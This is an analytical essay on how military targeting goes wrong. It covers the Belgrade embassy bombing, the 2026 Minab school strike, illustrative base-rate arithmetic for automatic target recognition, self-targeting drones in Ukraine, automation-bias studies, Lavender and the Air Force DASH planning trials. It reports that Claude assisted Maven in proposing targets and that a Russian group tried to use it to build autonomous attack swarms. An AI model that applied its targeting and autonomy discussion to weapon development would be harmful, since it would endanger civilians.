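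The United States later paid China $28 million for the damage to the embassy and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China has never accepted that the attack was an accident. The British newspaper *The Observer* reported in October 1999 that it was deliberate, which American and British officials denied. Tenet's account fits the records he described, but it is the CIA's explanation of its own failure.

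### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, several munitions hit a walled compound in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They struck at least five buildings, including the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that staff had begun phoning parents to collect their children after news that Tehran was being bombed. One father collected his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

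Physical evidence points to a Tomahawk cruise missile. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments of one. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. It is still unknown how many munitions hit the school itself.

In Minab, the planners reportedly had an outdated description of the building, but its location seems to have been right. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, made the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told *The Washington Post* (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show American responsibility. The *Post* also reported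 that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. In Belgrade, by contrast, the planners had a legitimate target in mind but got its location wrong.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to the Air Force Times. The school also got its own entrance. A database entry made before these changes could have been correct at the time, which would make the attack a clear example of a plan based on outdated data.

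At the previous section's hypothetical rate of one change of use every ten years, such an entry has a 50 percent chance of being out of date after seven years and a 63 percent chance after ten. An entry that old is weak evidence of what a building is now, although few military buildings that change use become schools.

### Which checks could have found the school?

At least one US intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The digital tool that held the analyst's note was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. A US official gave the Associated Press a matching account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the attack but that the finding did not spread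 far enough among the agencies and staffs. The people who developed the target did not know that the building was a school.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out deficiencies in 2020. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

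The Decoder cites *The New York Times* as saying that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up, and should have shown both the wall and the separate entrance. That would complicate the usual explanation that the pictures were too old. Newer pictures might not have prevented the mistake, because someone would still have had to look at them without assuming that the database label was true.

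In July, CNN reported that the platform on which staff develop targets had built-in alerts that repeatedly told them to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN said senior commanders bypassed the alerts in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and two of its three sources gave the reason as "expediency". If this account is accurate, the check worked as designed, and people with the authority to override it did so. The sources are anonymous, and Central Command did not answer The New Arab's request for comment.

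Staff can also request target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI programme for targeting, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

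A separate check against a list of protected sites might have caught the error, as it should have in Belgrade. Specialist teams help compile these no-strike lists and work with commanders to confirm that targets are military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the lists, and that people there already knew the lists were out of date. The cuts may well have removed a chance to find the school, but the stale entry and the unread note predated them by years.

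A Reuters investigation found that the school had a website and was active on social media. Some targeting specialists have suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having people review any conflicts. This would be useful mainly because the information would come from outside the military's own databases.

The large number of targets made every weakness in the checks more dangerous. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure repeated by The Decoder. At the invented rates from the previous section, three independent checks would let about 1.6 serious errors through in 3,000 plans, while three checks that all relied on one database would let through 18. Neither number is an estimate of what happened in Iran, but even a good review process is likely to let some errors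 through when it handles thousands of targets.

People could have corrected the missile's course after launch only if they had a working link to it and realised in time that it needed redirecting. No published account suggests that anyone realised this in time.

### How many people died?

Counts of the dead in Minab differ partly because many bodies were unrecognisable and partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. The conflict-monitoring group Airwars spent months matching names from public sources, so its figure is the easiest to check. The prosecutor in Minab gave a very similar total in April, and *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks that total down into students, teachers, parents and others. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) used a higher total in a letter of 13 July.

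| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 named, and up to 168 | 123 | Associated Press |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156, including an unborn child | 120 students | DeCamp |
| Iranian authorities | At least 175 | No figure | Human Rights Watch |
| Senators' letter, citing reports | At least 175 | About 120 | U.S. Senate |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |

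News reports seem to use the number 168 for two different counts. The Associated Press gives it as state media's total for all the dead, while The New Arab reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The named victims fit the Associated Press version much better. Airwars estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

### Has the Pentagon published its findings?

The Pentagon had not done so by 15 October 2026, the date of the latest detailed news. The head of Central Command told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports. In July senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation. According to DeCamp on Antiwar.com, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections, although officials said it had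 been nearly complete for months.

The US government has not accepted responsibility either. President Donald Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The physical evidence and the officials' accounts make American responsibility very likely. The explanation of how the error got through is less certain, because it depends on a document the public cannot read.

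### Did AI choose the school?

Public evidence does not settle whether AI contributed. The Tomahawk flew to coordinates from its plan, so AI could only have contributed before launch, when people were choosing or checking targets.

The American military did use AI for that work elsewhere in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven worked with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did are hard to reconcile. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says it does not directly create targets but helps other software identify points of interest. The difference may be whether a suggested site counts as a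 target before a person approves it.

Investigators looked into whether AI caused the mistake in Minab. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation about AI was wrong and that its sources blamed people. But in October, Bloomberg reported that the unreleased investigation listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

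These accounts need not conflict. People could have left a wrong entry in the database, and others could have trusted software that ranked or passed on targets from it. The software would not have created the error, but it could have passed it along faster and made the target list look better checked than it was. This is only a plausible reading of a one-line summary. It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude ever processed the school's entry, whether either flagged it, or what exactly people relied on AI to do.

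### Where the four cases agree and differ

Only the 2018 accident happened because something broke. In 1999, a temperature problem sent the Global Hawk to an unusual part of its plan, but the aircraft could still fly, land and steer, and the damage occurred because it carried out a command. The bombs and missiles in Belgrade and Minab hit the buildings that people had aimed them at.

The cases differ a good deal in how long the mistake had existed, and in whether anyone already knew better.

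| Case | What was wrong | Age of the error when it did harm | Who already had better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, 1999 | A flying speed in a taxi command | Probably weeks or months | Nobody, as far as the record shows |
| Global Hawk, 2018 | Three missing airfields | Weeks at least | Unclear |
| Belgrade, 1999 | A wrong location, and an old entry for the embassy | About three weeks for the location, three years for the entry | Diplomats who had visited the embassy |
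| Minab, 2026 | An old description of a building | Roughly ten years | An analyst who noted the change in 2019 |

Loss of contact was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. The pilot in 2018 could command the aircraft but had nowhere useful to send it. The B-2 had two people on board. In Minab, even a perfect link to the missile would have connected it to people who believed the building was part of a naval base. A link helps only if someone at the other end learns of the error in time, and in both attacks the relevant knowledge was held in a different office.

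Better sensors on the machine would also have helped in some cases but not others. A simple onboard limit on ground speed could have stopped the Global Hawk in 1999. Matching the school's roof against a stored picture would probably have revealed nothing. The wall and the new entrance were visible from above, but the missile would have needed an instruction to look for them, and anyone who knew enough to write that instruction would have taken the school off the target list.

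## What happens when the plan names a kind of target and the machine picks one?

In Belgrade and Minab, people chose the building and the weapons went there. Planners can also launch a weapon without choosing a specific object. They give it an area to search, a time limit and a target profile, which describes the kind of object it may attack, and the weapon attacks something that fits the profile. At launch, nobody knows which object that will be or whether the area contains one.

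In the older American weapons that Work describes, the target profile is an entry in a library of approved targets. Software compares each object the sensors detect with the library, and the weapon does not attack if nothing matches. Newer drones can use a neural network, which is software that learns from example images what a tank or a fuel container looks like. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that developers train these networks on examples of a category and never show them the actual object the weapon will attack.

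### Which decisions move into the plan?

An analyst who proposes one building as a target can study it, find out who uses it, and drop it from the list. Planners who approve a target profile have to make the same judgments about every object the machine might encounter, including objects they have never seen.

Developers make some of the targeting decisions when they choose and label the training images, perhaps a year before the mission and probably without knowing where the weapon will go. If every picture of a fuel tank shows a white cylinder in summer, the network may miss a green tank under snow and may mistake a white water tank for a fuel tank. The training images also need to include things the weapon should leave alone, and somebody has to think of them.

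Planners or developers also set a recognition threshold. The network scores how well each object fits the category, and the weapon treats any object that scores above the threshold as a target. With a low threshold, the weapon finds more of the real targets but also accepts more wrong objects. If a person is watching the video, the software can refer doubtful cases to that person, but once the weapon is out of contact, it decides those cases using only the threshold.

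A profile of an object also leaves out the people around it. A fuel tank has the same shape whether the yard is empty or drivers are queuing beside it. The only protection for bystanders is the planners' forecast of who will be there at that hour, unless the software detects people and the plan requires the weapon to hold off when it does.

### How many of the machine's choices are right?

Suppose that a search area contains 10 real targets and 1,000 harmless objects that look somewhat like them. The software detects 95 percent of the real targets and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the look-alikes. (All these numbers are invented.) On average it selects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real targets and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 look-alikes. The share of its selections that are right is

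9.5 / (9.5 + 20) = 0.32

Only about a third of the selections are right, even though the software rejects 98 percent of the look-alikes. There are a hundred times as many look-alikes as targets, so the 2 percent it wrongly accepts still outnumber the real targets it selects by about two to one. Statisticians call the share of real targets among all the objects the base rate.

Testing can easily hide this problem. If testers showed the same software 1,000 pictures of targets and 1,000 pictures of look-alikes, it would select 950 targets and 20 look-alikes, and 98 percent of its selections would be right.

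The result also changes with the area, as the table shows for the same software with the same threshold.

| Search area | Real targets | Look-alikes | Real targets selected | Look-alikes selected | Selections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial district | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 32 percent |
| Remote depot | 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 1 | 90 percent |
| Same depot after the targets have left | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 | None |

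A staff that had good results with the profile at the depot could make a serious planning error by reusing it in the industrial district. The last row shows a stale plan, where the targets have left the depot before the weapon searches it. A weapon with one warhead that searched the whole depot would still have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of finding something to attack.

Planners can compensate by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more targets. If a higher threshold cut detection to 70 percent and false alarms to 0.2 percent, the software would select 7 of the 10 real targets in the industrial district and 2 look-alikes, so 78 percent of its selections would be right. To detect 95 percent of the targets there and still have 90 percent of its selections be right, the software would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the original rate.

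These averages understate the uncertainty. Look-alikes of the same design tend to fool software in the same way, so a district with hundreds of identical water tanks might produce no false selections or hundreds. Planners seldom know how many look-alikes an area contains. The calculation also counts a selection as right whenever the object is a real target, regardless of who is nearby.

People make these mistakes too. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused to misidentified targets, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. Work expects better recognition software to reduce such errors, which is plausible. A human observer with the same error rates would do no better in the industrial district. But a human observer may notice that the place is full of civilian tanks and become more careful,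 which a weapon with a fixed threshold cannot do.

### How did earlier weapons limit the risk?

Users of earlier weapons limited the number of look-alikes largely by choosing where to deploy them. According to Work, the risk that the CAPTOR mine would attack the wrong thing was extremely low, and most of the reasons concern where it was laid rather than its electronics. There were no civilian objects under water where it operated, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. The mine also ignored surface ships. With the number of look-alikes close to zero, even a mediocre recognition system might have been safe there.

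The anti-ship Tomahawk had a harder task, because merchant ships use the same water as warships. A crew fired it along a bearing toward the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found no target at the end of that flight, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached. In the earlier example, that area held about three other ships after 30 minutes and thirteen after an hour. A missile that could not tell ships apart would have about a one in four chance of picking the right one after 30 minutes, and about one in fourteen after an hour. The US Navy never used this version in combat and no longer has it in service.

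Radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy find targets by their transmissions. A radar that guides missiles sends out a fairly distinctive signal, so a narrow target profile should match few civilian objects. LOCAAS, the American weapon for hunting missile launchers, had to search on land, where other large vehicles are common. When the search area was close, it arrived with more fuel and could search more ground, so it could encounter more vehicles that looked like launchers, even with the same target library.

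### How is this different from a drone that locks on?

A person chooses the target for most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine. The pilot finds and marks a vehicle on the video, and the software steers the drone toward it even if jamming cuts the link. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use of this guidance began in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that such systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves.

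In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a trial of this technology that it ran with Brave1, a defence innovation organisation. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The ministry says a person still decides whether to strike.

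At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, so the pilot's judgement is 20 seconds old at impact. The software might switch to another vehicle that crosses in front of the first, but that would be an execution error, because the pilot had chosen a particular vehicle. The trial's pass mark is little evidence about such mistakes, because it counts hits and does not yield a false-alarm rate. A drone that hits only half the time would also have an even chance of passing.

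The same drone can sometimes work with or without a pilot. According to *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, soldiers of the country's Khartiia brigade said in March that they were using one such drone, the Bumblebee, whose AI can recognize a target from a database, lock on and guide the drone to it. An observer who sees only the hardware may therefore be unable to tell whether a person chose the target.

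### What happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026?

Small Russian winged drones called Molniyas attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia that day. One exploded and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) give detailed summaries.

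According to the investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to a specific gas station. To stay on course, it could compare its camera view with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, software trained to recognise propane tanks would select one as the final target. People had therefore chosen the destination and the type of target, leaving the software to choose only which tank to hit.

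The evidence for autonomy comes from several parts of the wreckage and from the drones' behaviour in flight, and each supports a somewhat different conclusion.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody steered the drone remotely | Whether it was flying to a fixed point that people had chosen |
| No radio signals from any of the roughly six drones in the group | Nobody was receiving video from them | The same |
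| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition | The drone could process images on board | What the software did with them |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by camera | How it chose its final target |
| Readable code showing which objects developers had trained it to recognise | Software was meant to pick the final target | Whether it had picked one before the crash |

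The code is the most important evidence, because the Nvidia computer alone would prove little. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a larger attack drone that had the same type of module and also a radio link for direct control from Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was one of its products. It told Gizmodo, for *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after a sale.

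It is less clear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas. The reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper's article did not show the fatal drone. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says that the readable data came from drones that did not explode. Investigators may therefore have inferred part of the fatal drone's behaviour from others of the same type.

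Intact examples are also hard to study. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that one intercepted Molniya with AI had a separate circuit to blow it up if someone opened the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Even so, investigators had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before the July attack.

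Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, so nearly all the evidence comes from its opponent in the war. Still, the evidence that Russia sent self-targeting drones to Zaporizhzhia is strong. The reporters saw the hardware, Nvidia identified it, and the missing antennas and the code both fit that explanation. The drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii was probably running the same software, though this is less certain.

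### Was the failure in the plan, the navigation or the recognition?

The drone did not reach the propane tanks. The Insider says it failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded nearby, while Tu.no and Gizmodo say it hit a wall. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that civilians were sheltering near where it exploded.

Several different failures could have caused this collision:

- The planned approach may have been too low, or may have come from a direction in which the building was in the way. That would be a planning error.
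- Planners may have assumed that the drone could avoid buildings when it could not, which would also be a planning error.
- The drone may have drifted off a clear route or turned too slowly to follow it. That would be an execution error.
- The recognition software may have mistaken part of the building for a tank and steered toward it.

The published findings do not show which one happened. To find out, investigators would need to compare the planned route with the path the drone flew, and to know what the software had selected in the last few seconds. The terrain images and the list of objects the software was trained to recognise reveal the drone's purpose, but not why it hit the wall. The accounts of the collision best fit a problem with the route or navigation, and none of them reports that the software recognised the wrong object.

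The choice of a gas station seems to have been deliberate rather than a planning mistake. A drone that reached the propane tanks might have killed the same three people, or more. A drone without target recognition could have hit the same wall by flying to the station's coordinates. The machine's selection of a tank may not have affected who died, but the plan did, because it sent an explosive to a place where civilians were likely to be, on a drone that nobody could call back.

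It is debatable whether this drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. Work explains that a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has selected the specific group of targets, even if the weapon then chooses among them, as the small munitions of the CBU-105 do. The tanks at one chosen gas station could arguably be such a group. If the drone would also have attacked a propane tank somewhere else after straying off course, it fits the autonomous definition much better. The operators had selected a place as well as a category of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who is concerned with who is responsible for such deaths, writes that they selected a category and not a victim.

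### What did Ukraine test near Bakhmut and in Crimea?

The Ukrainian test left far more to the machine. In June 2026, New Scientist published Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the trial, which took place in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without a person approving any strike. Another Small Wars Journal article says the drones were quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and that they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

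AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy said there was no video feed or any other connection, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." With a target profile this broad, false alarms are almost meaningless, because nearly anything the software recognises counts as a target. The safety of other people then depends on the choice of area. If only enemy soldiers are there, every person the drones hit is an enemy soldier, even if the software is poor. Better recognition would not protect a Ukrainian patrol or a remaining resident in the area, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, unless someone had first told the software to exclude them.

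The evidence for this test is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes from one person, who makes drones for a living and believes Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting. Kyiv has not confirmed the account, and officials have a reason not to, because the rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said the company has not repeated the trial. There was no video from the drones, so anyone who wanted to know what they had hit needed evidence from another source.

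More recently, Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, disclosed the tests in July 2026. Meduza says no deaths from them had been reported by late August, while Gizmodo says only that there were no civilian casualties. The tests are hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's statement that a person decides whether to strike, unless the ministry means only the systems it has approved for regular use.

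### Have there been later cases?

Russia had begun using such drones before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and their use seems to be spreading. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing them against that city since May 2026. That month, Russian forces attacked gas stations in Kharkiv with V2U drones, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Beskrestnov says in the article that people can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse. That plan specifies even less than the one for Zaporizhzhia, because nobody has chosen a particular warehouse. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*, the V2U can fly for up to an hour, so it can pass many buildings that the planners never considered.

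Beskrestnov said in July that AI had begun to appear on ordinary Molniya drones on all fronts, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). By his count, Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, most of them presumably without AI. In September, the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its Claude model to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). That report does not link the project to any strike.

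On 13 November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz still listed only the soldiers near Bakhmut and the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia as killed by such machines. The true number could be higher, because if a drone's computer does not survive the explosion, investigators may be unable to tell whether the machine or a person chose the target.

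## Why do reviewers approve faulty plans?

Once the drone in Zaporizhzhia was in the air, nobody could correct its plan. On such a mission, the review before launch is the last time a person can catch a mistake. Yet people reviewed and approved the incomplete Global Hawk plan in 2018 and the targets in Belgrade and Minab. In Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Reviewers can also miss an error when they follow the full procedure.

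### Trusting the computer over the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Following the aid's wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm is an error of omission.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a simulated flight task to measure how often people act on a computer's false prompts and how often they miss events it fails to mention. Aviation Today (2000) reports that half of the 80 student volunteers had a computer that prompted them to act, while the others had only the instruments. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and warned the students with the computer that it was not. When the computer prompted an action that the instruments contradicted, students made the wrong choice about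 65 percent of the time. When it failed to mention an event that the instruments showed, they missed the event 41 percent of the time. Students without a computer missed only 3 percent of the same events. There is no comparable figure for false prompts, because the students without a computer received none.

Pilots made similar mistakes in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A warning system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs to look for. The same pilots wrote afterward that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore sincerely but mistakenly report having checked something.

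In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. After some practice, each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. With an AI adviser, the predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, where it peaked, and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching was sometimes correct, but the pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people trust it more than they would if they knew almost nothing or a lot about it.

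Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In rounds with wrong advice, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent after the researchers adjusted for age, skill and other differences. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but the study counts any failure to switch as a rejection, so some of these people may have been confident in their first answer.

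The result is encouraging about military training, but cadets are not experienced targeting staff, and they took the test three years after the public did. The task was also easier than many real reviews because participants formed their own judgment before they saw the advice, while someone who reviews a finished plan sees the recommendation first. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a missing airfield or a school that nobody has flagged.

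Improving the planning software may not solve this problem, because reviewers may become worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### How many seconds does each target get?

Review load is the amount of checking that each reviewer has to do in the time available. If every target gets an equal share of attention, then

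seconds per target = (reviewers × working seconds per reviewer) / targets

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours have 288,000 seconds between them. The table uses an invented error rate, with 2 percent of targets containing a serious error, and invented catch rates that fall as reviewers hurry.

| Targets per day | Time per target | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
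| 100 | 48 minutes | 70 percent | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 40 percent | 12 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 10 percent | 180 |

The number of targets grows a hundredfold, but the number of missed errors grows three-hundredfold because reviewers have more errors to find and less time to find each one.

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, software that helped the Israeli military choose targets in Gaza but did not control any weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants, and that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point. They also said the military knew the system was only 90 percent accurate, a figure that Ynetnews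 says came from checking a random sample.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024). Another, in a *Guardian* report reposted by Ednews, described contributing nothing except "a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while ten-minute checks would take more than 6,000 hours. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and confirming that each target is male would remove only the women among them.

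Israel's military disputes this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. Under its rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF adds that such tools reduce errors by giving analysts better access to information. It does not say how long the checks take.

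The two accounts conflict directly on one point, since Abraham reported that officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence thoroughly. The *Guardian* published a similar story, but it adds little independent confirmation because, according to The Washington Times (2024), the *Guardian* received the same six officers' accounts from Abraham. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure is therefore credible as some officers' description of their own work, but it is weak evidence about the whole campaign.

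If the reviews were that short, automation bias would be only part of the reason. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, also points to tired analysts and pressure to approve many targets. Extra training would do little to relieve that pressure. Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that human judgment be treated as a limited resource, which would mean deciding in advance which targets most need it.

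### Why can a second reviewer add so little?

As the earlier arithmetic showed, adding reviewers helps less than expected if they all rely on one database. It can also fail to help when reviewers work together. In another experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow false directions from the automation and to miss events it had not reported, possibly because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task.

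Training some of the participants about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Training can teach people to question a recommendation on the screen, but teaching them to notice that something is absent is harder. Making reviewers accountable may help, though the evidence is mixed. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create accountability experimentally, performance did not change significantly, so it may just be that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

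Reviewers with different jobs can still miss the same error. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Both advisers need to know what the target is. If the target folder describes a school as part of a naval base, both could do their jobs well and still approve the strike.

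A reviewer who sees only the finished folder can check whether it is consistent, but a consistent folder can still identify the wrong building, as the bomber crew's folder for Belgrade did. The reviewer would learn more by locating the building again from the street address, or by describing it from a recent photograph before reading the database label. Either check takes much longer than reading a recommendation, so reviewers with a heavy load tend to skip it.

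### What happened when software wrote the plans?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They compared military staff with planning software on tasks such as matching weapons to targets. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The table shows the main results of the other two.

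| Experiment | Task | People | Software | Share of options judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Choose aircraft and weapons for given targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officially about the same for both |
| DASH 3 | Work out courses of action for less familiar problems | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | People 48 percent, best tool 97 percent |

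The DASH 2 timings come from Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that some of the software's options were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs is more positive in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and describes the software as about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, because some of the human options probably had faults too.

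Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take one person 50 hours. In practice, staff would look only at the few solutions the software ranked highest, so they would also have to trust its ranking.

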